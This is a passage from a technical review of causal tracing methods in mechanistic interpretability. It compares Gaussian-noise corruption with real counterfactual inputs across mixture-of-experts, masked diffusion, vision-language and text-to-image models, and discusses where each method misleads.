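| 3σ | 5.70 | 0.46 | 8.1% |
| 4σ | 6.00 | 0.48 | 8.0% |

Most of the damage appears between 1σ and 2σ. Meng and colleagues compared only 1σ with 3σ, so they couldn't locate this transition. In Qwen3, the usual level of 3σ is already on the flat part of the curve, so a modest error in the noise level would change little. The expert's share of the repair hardly varies with the noise level. However, the experimenters chose the expert and the facts at 3σ, so the table doesn't show whether they would have chosen the same expert at another level.

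The average also combines very different results for different kinds of facts. Restoring expert 69 raised the logit difference by more than 1 for facts about countries, headquarters and places of work, by 0.43 for native languages, and by almost zero for genres. Each group contains only five to twelve facts, but the pattern suggests that expert 69 helps more with places than with facts in general.

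Saynova and colleagues found a more serious version of this problem in GPT-2 XL, where averaging results across recall, shortcuts and guesswork produced a trace that looked like recall alone. The mixture-of-experts study doesn't separate its facts by how the model reaches the answer. Requiring a clear lead for the true answer removes prompts on which the model is undecided, but a confident answer can still come from a surface cue, such as an Italian-sounding name.

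### Models that fill in masked words

A masked diffusion model starts with a row of mask tokens where the answer should go and predicts a token for every masked position at once. It then fills one or more positions, usually those where its top prediction has the highest probability rather than the leftmost ones, and repeats the process with the rest still masked. Attention runs in both directions, so each position can use the tokens before and after it.

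Park and Jo compared two of these models with ordinary models of similar size. They paired LLaDA-8B, which its developers trained from scratch, with LLaMA-3-8B, and Dream-7B, which was initialized from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, with Qwen2.5-7B itself. They appended eight mask tokens to each prompt and measured the probability of the correct answer at the first mask. They used a single pass through the model because filling in the masks over several passes would mix the effects of different steps.

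They added noise only to the subject, as in ordinary models, and left the mask tokens intact, which keeps the comparison between the two kinds of models direct. Adding noise to the mask tokens would also disturb the place where the model produces its answer without removing any information about the subject, because those tokens contain nothing about the fact.

Two-way attention changes what a trace can show in LLaDA and Dream, because every position can use the subject's full name from the first layer onwards. In an ordinary model, noise in the subject can't affect earlier positions, and the last subject token is the first position with access to the whole name.

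All four models had an early site at the last subject token, mainly in the MLPs, and a late site at the answer position, mainly in attention. The early site in LLaDA is more informative than the one in Dream, which Dream could have inherited from Qwen. LLaDA's early site shows that the last subject token can be special even when earlier tokens can attend to it.

The token at which the early MLP effect peaks varies between models, however. In three further pairs of models, the effect again fell within the subject, but in the small model DiffuGPT-m it peaked at the first subject token.

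### Confidence and the height of the peak

The masked models' early peaks were lower and more spread out. Because the four models differ in confidence, Park and Jo divided each model's facts into thirds by the probability of the correct answer in the clean run. They measured recovery as the share of lost probability that a restoration brings back.

| Model | Average probability in the clean run | Peak recovery, least confident third | Middle third | Most confident third |
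|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.71 | 72.6% | 65.4% | 85.9% |
| LLaDA-8B (masked) | 0.54 | 17.7% | 16.7% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.49 | 72.0% | 68.9% | 77.0% |
| Dream-7B (masked) | 0.45 | 33.6% | 34.1% | 52.6% |

In every model, the peak was highest for the most confident third, and it stayed at the same site. In three of the four models, the peak was lower for the middle third than for the least confident third, so it did not rise steadily with confidence.

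Differences in confidence don't explain the gap between the two kinds of models. For facts with a clean probability between 0.5 and 0.6, the peak was 76% in LLaMA and 19% in LLaDA. Above 0.9, the peaks were 86% and 49%. Dream's peak was also below Qwen's at every level of confidence, though by a smaller margin.

Park and Jo conclude that recall in the masked models is spread across more layers and positions. That is plausible, since each token of the subject can carry information about the whole name to the answer. But two-way attention also spreads the noise's effects to more positions, so restoring one of them will repair less, even if the model recalls the fact in much the same place. A trace that used a real alternative subject instead of noise would help separate these explanations, because the other positions would then hold ordinary values.

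Two models can also be equally confident but reach their answers in different ways, since one may recall more of its answers while the other guesses more. Park and Jo apparently started with the same 1,209 prompts in which Saynova and colleagues had found possible shortcuts for 510 of GPT-2 XL's answers. For each model, Park and Jo kept the prompts it answered correctly, so the models' sets differ.

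Two checks without noise support the location of the early site. Park and Jo set the MLP outputs in windows of ten layers to zero in the clean run. Ranking the layers by the resulting damage gave an order similar to the trace's, with rank correlations of 0.95 in LLaDA and 0.98 in Dream. A gradient-based measure gave correlations of 0.90 and 0.98. Neighbouring windows share most of their layers, which smooths the curves and makes high correlations easier to obtain. Still, all three methods point to the early and middle layers, so noise alone can't have produced that pattern.

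### Where the traces helped editing

The traces predicted good layers for editing in one masked model but not in the other. Park and Jo applied MEMIT to four adjacent layers at a time and compared its success with the tracing effect at those layers. The rank correlation across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working in later layers after the tracing effect had fallen. In DiffuGPT-m, the tracing effect peaked at the first subject token, but edits there succeeded only 62% of the time, compared with 91% at the last subject token.

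The main obstacle to editing LLaDA was the length of the new answer, not location. When the answer grew from one token to four, the success rate fell from 92% to 27% in LLaDA, but only from 98% to 89% in LLaMA. MEMIT had optimised the new answer for an input in which every answer token was masked, but LLaDA also has to produce a longer answer correctly at steps where some tokens are already filled in. When Park and Jo included such partly filled answers in the optimisation, LLaDA's success rate with four-token answers rose to 73%, with the same layers edited. A trace that uses single-token answers and one pass can't detect this problem.

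### Noise on a whole passage

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) added noise to the token embeddings of an argument instead of a name. The prompts are workplace conversations in which four sources estimate the same quantity, such as the share of customers a company retains. One source, an analyst, gives either a number alone or a number with a description of the method and statistics. In some versions the statistics are impossible. For example, a sample of 2,400 customers can't yield a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%, which is about 50 times too narrow.

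Models often recognised such errors when they reviewed the claim on its own. In the conversation, impossible statistics still gave a lone analyst about 74% as much extra influence as valid ones did.

To see how the analyst's text affects the answer, Pradhan and Goley added 3σ noise to the description of the method and the statistics. They then restored clean values one layer at a time across a whole stretch of text. The model, Qwen3 32B, had to give its estimate without first writing out its reasoning.

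Symmetric token replacement would be awkward here. The obvious replacement is the same message without the method or statistics, but in the public health scenario this shortens the message from 63 words to 16, so the positions no longer line up. The valid and impossible versions nearly line up, differing in that scenario by two characters in one coefficient, and swapping them would test the most interesting difference. But the models give nearly the same estimate for both, so the total effect would be close to zero and a restoration would have little to repair.

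Noise avoids both problems, but it only shows whether the passage influences the estimate and doesn't isolate the effect of the statistics' validity. Pradhan and Goley traced the valid and impossible versions separately and got almost identical curves. In both, the analyst's text had the larger effect in the lower layers, and the position where the model writes its answer began to have the larger effect at around layers 46 to 52.

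The early part of this pattern comes partly from the method itself, since restoring text before the model has processed it removes the damage directly. The similar curves are also weak evidence that the model ignores validity, because each curve measures the effect of a long passage in which only a few characters differ.

More direct support comes from a second analysis, which compares the two real versions without noise and measures how much each attention head and MLP pushes the output towards the analyst's answer. When impossible statistics replaced valid ones, no group of components pushed the answer back towards the other sources.

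Noise poses a particular risk in a task about credibility, because garbling a message may make its author less believable. Fornasiere and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B can identify which of two sentences received noise, though they added the noise inside the layers and not to the embeddings. If the model also detects noise in the analyst's message, some of the restored influence may come from removing the garbling. Replacing the message with readable text of equal length on an unrelated subject would help measure how much.

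### Recovery ratios above 1

Pradhan and Goley measured the effect on the first digit of the estimate. They calculated its expected value from the probabilities of the ten digits,

$$\hat E=\sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(d)$$

and defined recovery as

$$\rho=\frac{\hat E_{\text{restored}}-\hat E_{\text{corrupted}}}{\hat E_{\text{clean}}-\hat E_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A recovery of 0 means no repair, and 1 means a return to the clean estimate. For example, suppose the expected digit is 5.5 in the clean run and 7.5 in the corrupted one. A restoration that brings it to 6.5 has a recovery of 0.5, while one that brings it to 5.0 overshoots the clean estimate and has a recovery of 1.25.

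In the second case, the model has moved further towards the analyst than it did with the intact message. This can happen when a restoration repairs the text that favours the analyst but leaves noise in the text that would have weakened its effect. A value above 1 is an overshoot, so it can't be read as a share of the original effect.

Small denominators can also produce extreme recovery values. If noise moves the expected digit only from 7.4 to 7.5, a restored digit of 7.3 gives a recovery of 2 and one of 7.7 gives −2, although both are close to the clean value. In an average, a few such cases can outweigh many in which the passage mattered. The marketing scenario had several of these extreme ratios.

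To limit their influence, Pradhan and Goley replaced the highest and lowest 5% of values with the values at the cut-offs. This keeps the average from becoming extremely large but leaves the unreliable cases in it. Other studies address the problem earlier. Park and Jo excluded facts with a clean probability below 0.1 when they matched models by confidence, and the mixture-of-experts study required a minimum level of damage. Li and Janson divided one average by another, so no single prompt's small total effect could dominate the result.

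The measure can mislead in two more ways. The first digit doesn't always rise with the number, since going from 9% to 10% changes it from 9 to 1. The result also depends on where the restored text begins and ends. In one version, the analyst used technical jargon unsuited to the task, and the experimenters' fixed boundary split the phrase in two. In the public health scenario, restoring the first half moved the estimate away from its clean value, while restoring the second half moved it back. Pradhan and Goley attribute the negative recovery to the split, because neither half means much without the other.

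### Searching for sets of components

In every experiment above, the researchers chose in advance what to restore, such as one block, one window of layers or one stretch of text. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, instead search for the set of components with the largest joint effect. They insert corrupted values into a clean run, so the search finds sets that do the most damage when corrupted rather than sets that can repair the answer.

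Testing every set of attention heads is impossible, because GPT-2 small has 144 heads and there are more than 700 trillion ways to choose ten of them. Ranking heads by their separate effects is quick but misses interactions, such as those in an OR circuit.

Yan and colleagues give each component a dial $m_i$ between 0 and 1 and set its output to

$$\bar h_i=(1-m_i)\,f_i(\bar g_i)+m_i\,h'_i$$

Here $f_i(\bar g_i)$ is what the component computes from its current input, and $h'_i$ is its value in the corrupted run. At $m_i=0$ the component works normally, and at $m_i=1$ it has the corrupted value. Because the dials are continuous, gradient descent can adjust all of them at once. It minimises

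$$\frac{1}{1+\ell}+\lambda_1\sum_i m_i+\lambda_2\sum_i m_i(1-m_i)$$

where $\ell$ is the effect of the intervention, which for facts is the fall in the correct answer's probability. The second term keeps the set small, and the third pushes each dial towards 0 or 1. Yan and colleagues gradually increase both penalties, select the components with a dial above 0.5, and stop when the set is small enough.

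The experiments tested attention heads on sentences about gender stereotypes, corrupted by swapping a pronoun. The table shows the joint effects for GPT-2 medium on one dataset when each method selects 20% of the heads. The greedy method adds one head at a time and retests all the remaining heads after each addition. Its running time is for selecting up to 40% of the heads.

| Method | Joint effect | Time (minutes) |
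|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 random sets | 0.153 | 7.2 |
| Heads with the largest separate effects | 0.201 | 2.8 |
| Greedy | 0.224 | 357 (up to 40% of heads) |
| Gradient search | 0.218 | 1.6 |

The gradient search came close to the greedy result in a small fraction of the time. Yan and colleagues corrupted CounterFact prompts with noise and searched among individual MLP neurons. The gradient search again found more damaging sets than those chosen by ranking neurons separately or drawing them at random.

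Some researchers search for sets of neurons whose corruption lowers the answer's probability, and they interpret a large effect on facts as a sign that the selected neurons are crucial for retaining knowledge. But when the corruption is noise, the search can also select neurons that never held the fact, because their noisy outputs disrupt the layers above. A search over thousands of neurons has many more chances to find such a set than a trace that tests a few fixed windows.

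A useful check would be to insert values from a prompt about another subject into the same neurons. If the neurons carry the information that identifies the subject, this should make the other subject's answer more likely.

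## Models that combine images and text

Researchers have also added noise to the vectors that represent an image. In a model that answers questions about photographs, an image encoder first divides the photograph into small square patches and computes a vector for each one. In models such as LLaVA, a small network converts these vectors into visual tokens, which join the word embeddings in the prompt. BLIP keeps the image vectors outside the prompt, and text positions in its text layers attend to them through cross-attention. LLaVA uses 576 visual tokens per image and BLIP uses 577 vectors, whereas the name of a landmark is rarely more than a few tokens long.

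Researchers can swap one landmark's name for another and keep the rest of the sentence identical, but swapping one photograph for another changes more than the subject. Two images of the same size give the same number of vectors, so the positions line up, but a goat rarely fills the same patches as a puppy, and the light, background and camera angle also differ. Adding noise doesn't require a second photograph, so it was an obvious first choice for images.

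### Noise on the image in BLIP

Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) adapted causal tracing to BLIP in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*. BLIP's question encoder reads the image, and its answer decoder reads the encoder's output. The study used questions about colour, such as "What is the color of the animal?", because BLIP answered 80% of these correctly, compared with 26% of questions about locations and 3% of questions about counts.

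One study multiplied the image vectors by noise instead of adding it. The noise had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5, and all 577 vectors received the same draw. The description doesn't specify whether a draw is a single number or a separate number for each entry. A single number would only stretch, shrink or reverse the vectors. Separate numbers would flip the sign of about 42% of the entries and give each noised vector a cosine similarity of about 0.20 with its clean version. The equivalent figure for 3σ noise added to an idealised word embedding is 0.32. Either way, the vectors typically become about five times as long.

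Palit and colleagues then restored one state at a time, at one token and one layer, for 200 questions with ten draws of noise each. In the question encoder, only the last of the 12 layers had a large effect, and it did so at every token. In the answer decoder, the last three layers mattered most. Palit and colleagues suggest that BLIP may process the image and the question separately until the final layer, or that the final layers may override earlier ones that also contribute.

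BLIP's design suggests a third explanation for the late peak. Each layer of the question encoder receives the image vectors again, so after a restoration at layer 5, layers 6 to 11 still receive the noisy vectors and can undo the repair. After a restoration at the last layer, no later layer can undo it. The late peak may therefore show only where the noise stops entering the encoder.

### A goat in place of the puppy

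Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, replaced the noise with a second photograph that differs in one property. They call these semantic image pairs. For a puppy lying on grass, the alternative is a goat lying on grass, and the model has to choose between "puppy" and "goat". They took the pairs from three datasets:

| Dataset | What differs within a pair | BLIP accuracy | LLaVA-1.5-7B accuracy |
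|---|---|---|---|
| SVO-Probes | Subject, verb or object | 16.1% | 40.9% |
| MIT-States | State of an object, such as a modern or an ancient building | 44.6% | 67.8% |
| Facial Expressions | Emotion on a face | 66.1% | 79.3% |

For each dataset they selected 500 questions that BLIP answered correctly, with the right option first in half of them. They then restored the outputs of attention and MLP layers at individual tokens. The middle MLP layers stood out when they used image pairs, but only the last MLP layers did when they used the noise from Palit and colleagues.

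Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that noise is unreliable for images, arguing that results from image pairs match the many studies that found the middle layers of transformers important, while results from noise don't. But those studies include the original trace by Meng and colleagues, which itself used Gaussian noise. The earlier findings also come largely from text models doing other tasks, so they can't establish the right answer for BLIP.

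A better reason to distrust this particular noise is that the model reads the image repeatedly. Later layers also keep reading the wrong image after a swap, but its vectors have an ordinary length. The noisy vectors are five times as long and may overwhelm whatever the researcher restored in the middle layers. Rescaling them to their normal length would test this. If the effect of restoring the middle layers then reappeared, the problem would be the size of the noise, not the use of noise as such.

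One weakness of image pairs is that the backgrounds vary within a pair. Golovanevsky and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that image encoders recognise objects reliably in different surroundings. That makes the background less likely to change the answer, but a restored value may still carry information about it. To control the background better, they used the image generator Stable Diffusion to repaint part of a photograph, for example turning the sand under a seated man into a chair. The repainted pairs gave very similar results to the natural ones, which is the best evidence that backgrounds didn't create the pattern, although some repainted images had visible faults, such as extra fingers.

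BLIP's 16.1% accuracy on SVO-Probes is also far below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Answers had to match the expected capitalization and verb form exactly, so many of the failures may be errors of wording rather than recognition. Even so, the tracing results cover only the minority of questions on which BLIP produced the expected word.

The attention patterns of individual heads give the method some independent support. In BLIP, swapping images and swapping the answer options both identified head 0 of cross-attention layer 3 as important. This head attends from the word for an object to the image patches that show the object. Golovanevsky and colleagues don't report using noise to search for important heads, so a search with noise might have found this head too.

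### Noise on the caption of an image generator

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion produce images from text. A text encoder turns the caption into vectors, and a second network, the UNet, starts from a random image and removes noise from it step by step, using the caption vectors through cross-attention. The random starting image is part of normal operation and is unrelated to the noise added to token embeddings for tracing.

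Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the relevant words, such as "Van Gogh" in a caption that asks for his style. They then restored either one state in the text encoder or, at every denoising step, one of the UNet's 70 layers. A generated image has no single correct token, so they measured success by CLIP-Score, which uses a separate model to rate how similar an image is to a caption. People rated a few restored images per attribute to set the threshold for counting a layer as important.

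In the UNet, the important layers were scattered and depended on the attribute. The first self-attention layer mattered for style but not for objects, colours or actions. In the text encoder, the only important state for all four attributes was the output of the first self-attention layer at the last subject token.

The UNet result is hard to interpret because copying a layer's clean values at every step may transfer the picture itself without showing how the UNet uses the caption. After the first few steps of the clean run, the half-finished image already looks like a Van Gogh, and the clean values of many layers reflect that. Consistent with this, when Basu and colleagues added noise to the entire caption embedding in an additional experiment, restoring certain layers still brought the image close to the original.

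The evidence is stronger for the single state in the text encoder. Basu and colleagues edited one matrix in each self-attention layer to remove styles and objects or update facts. Edits to the first layer worked, while edits to the other 11 had little effect. Editing therefore worked in the same layer that tracing had identified, an agreement that Hase and colleagues did not find when they tested language models fact by fact.

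Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, found no such single state in the text encoders of two newer image generators, SD-XL and DeepFloyd, and no strong effects in DeepFloyd's UNet. They therefore replaced the noise with a real alternative caption. Most of the UNet's cross-attention layers received "in the style of" a named artist, while a few adjacent layers received "in the style of painting". If the artist's style disappeared from the image, those few layers controlled it.

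In SD-XL, changing three of the 70 cross-attention layers was enough to remove a style. DeepFloyd also had such layers, but their location depended on the prompt. They began at layer 6 for the British monarch and at layer 12 for the President of the United States.

The newer method's use of a real alternative caption may not explain why its results differ from those of the 2023 trace, which found most cross-attention layers unimportant. The newer method also reversed the direction of the experiment by putting altered inputs into an otherwise clean run. If several cross-attention layers must all receive the artist's name, they act as an AND circuit, which restoring one layer at a time would miss. The results could therefore differ even if both experiments used the same alternative caption.

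### Changing the question and keeping the image

In models that answer questions about images, restoring clean activations sometimes has no clear effect after noise is added to the visual tokens. Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, studied LLaVA and a multimodal version of Phi-2, which has 729 visual tokens. They used a photograph of the Space Needle with the question "Which city is this building located in?" and added noise to all the visual tokens and to the words "this building". No restoration had a clear effect, even when they restored windows of ten layers.

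They blame the amount of noise, but restoring values at only one token position at a time may matter as much. If hundreds of visual tokens share the information about the building, restoring one leaves nearly all the damage in place.

Basu and colleagues then kept the image and replaced "this building" in the text with "Taj Mahal". The answer no longer depended on the image, so the probability of "Seattle" fell. Restoring MLP outputs in LLaVA now had the largest effect in layers 1 to 4, and restoring a single layer was enough. In a text-only model with the same language backbone, the effect was largest in layers 4 to 7, and the researchers had to restore five layers at once.

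The new corruption also changes what the trace measures. The corrupted run leaves the Space Needle's visual tokens intact, so a restored state doesn't have to supply the landmark's identity and may only need to signal that the question refers to the building in the picture. That could be why the effect appears so early and takes fewer layers than in the text-only model, where the swapped words are the only source of the landmark's identity. The experiment therefore gives little direct evidence about where LLaVA stores facts about landmarks.

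Editing a single MLP in these early layers raised the average probability of the correct answer from 0.07 to 0.82 on about 450 questions that LLaVA had answered wrongly. Edits to middle and late layers were less effective but also worked to some extent, as in text models.

### Noise on every visual token

Restoring clean activations can have an effect even when all the visual tokens are corrupted. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied why models report objects that aren't in the picture. They added 3σ noise to every visual token in five models, including a later LLaVA, and restored one attention or MLP block at a time. Their notation specifies a layer and a component but no token position, so they apparently restored each block at all positions, which would explain why they found effects where Basu and colleagues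 found none.

The noise reduced accuracy to chance, even though neighbouring patches often show the same thing. Averaging 100 visual tokens with the same content would cut independent noise from 3σ to 0.3σ, but the models evidently don't recover the image this way.

A yes-or-no question has an obvious wrong answer, so Liu and colleagues could use logit difference without a second image. They compared each block's effects on 1,000 questions about absent objects, some of which the model correctly answered "no" and some of which it incorrectly answered "yes". Blocks with larger effects on correct answers formed a "grounding pathway", and those with larger effects on wrong answers formed a "hallucination pathway".

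They also found that restoring grounding blocks usually favoured the right answer when the model had been right, and the wrong answer when it had been wrong. At least part of this reversal comes from the set-up, because restoring clean values should push the model back towards its clean-run answer, even if that answer was wrong.

In a second experiment, without noise, Liu and colleagues scaled down the outputs of the hallucination blocks while the model processed intact images. This reduced hallucinations by up to 76% and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. The blocks therefore influence the model's answers about intact images, but, as with edits to facts, this result alone doesn't validate the trace.

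### Other ways to build a pair

Editing a synthetic image is the closest visual equivalent to changing a single word. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines an image model that counts shapes. Deleting two squares from a drawing of three objects leaves everything else in place, so each patch has an exact counterpart. Copying vectors from the clean run for the remaining rectangle and one of the deleted squares raised the count only from 1 to 2.

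*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) pairs an image of an object in an altered colour with one in its usual colour. Replacing the hidden states at one layer with those from the usual-colour run changed the answer from the altered colour to the usual one. But the replacement covered every position in the sequence, which passes on the entire state of the other run. The model should then give the other run's answer whatever that layer does, so the change doesn't identify where the model decides between the two colours.

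A researcher can also keep the picture fixed and vary the prompt. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) gives a model a picture of a blue strawberry and a prompt that calls for an answer based on either the picture or the model's prior knowledge of strawberries. Both runs use the same image, so patching between them finds components that help select the source of the answer but can miss those that detect blue.

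### The same repair over a real image and over noise

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of the two corruptions. The paper examines how visual information reaches the last token, where the model produces its answer. The information can move there directly from the image tokens, or it can pass through the question tokens first.

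They took the hidden states of the question's words from a run with one image and inserted them, at all layers, into a run with something else in its place. In one experiment this was a real image with a different answer. In the other it was an image of random pixels. This differs from Gaussian noise on the visual tokens, because the random pixels still pass through the image encoder. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-4B:

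| Images | Task | Answer follows the inserted states, over a real image | Correct answer, over a noise image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Recognise an object | 0% | 100% |
| Synthetic | Relate two objects | 98% | 100% |
| Synthetic | Locate an object | 0% | 100% |
| Natural | Recognise an object | 3.3% | 81.9% |
| Natural | Relate two objects | 91.4% | 94.9% |
| Natural | Locate an object | 89.9% | 95.8% |

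For recognition, the words of the question seem to have no influence on the answer in the experiment with a real image, but they are enough to produce it in the one with a noise image. The answers in the last column come from a fixed set of options. This matters most for locating synthetic shapes, where the model often preferred a word outside the set, such as "center", but still ranked the correct position above the other options.

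Salazar and colleagues attribute the difference to competition between the image tokens and the words. The words hold a usable copy of the visual information, but the model follows the image tokens when the two disagree. A noise image provides no conflicting answer, so the model uses the copy. The researchers conclude that corrupting an image can reveal what a model could do rather than what it normally does, and they advise caution with traces that rely on image corruption.

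The copy isn't an artefact of the noise, since recognition accuracy didn't fall when Salazar and colleagues left a real image in place and only prevented the last token from attending to it. The noise experiment therefore correctly shows whether the words are sufficient, but it doesn't show that the model normally depends on them.

The experiment with two real images is also limited, because it only shows which source prevails when the image tokens and the words disagree. In a normal run, they come from the same picture and agree, and the 0% for recognition doesn't rule out that the model then draws on both.
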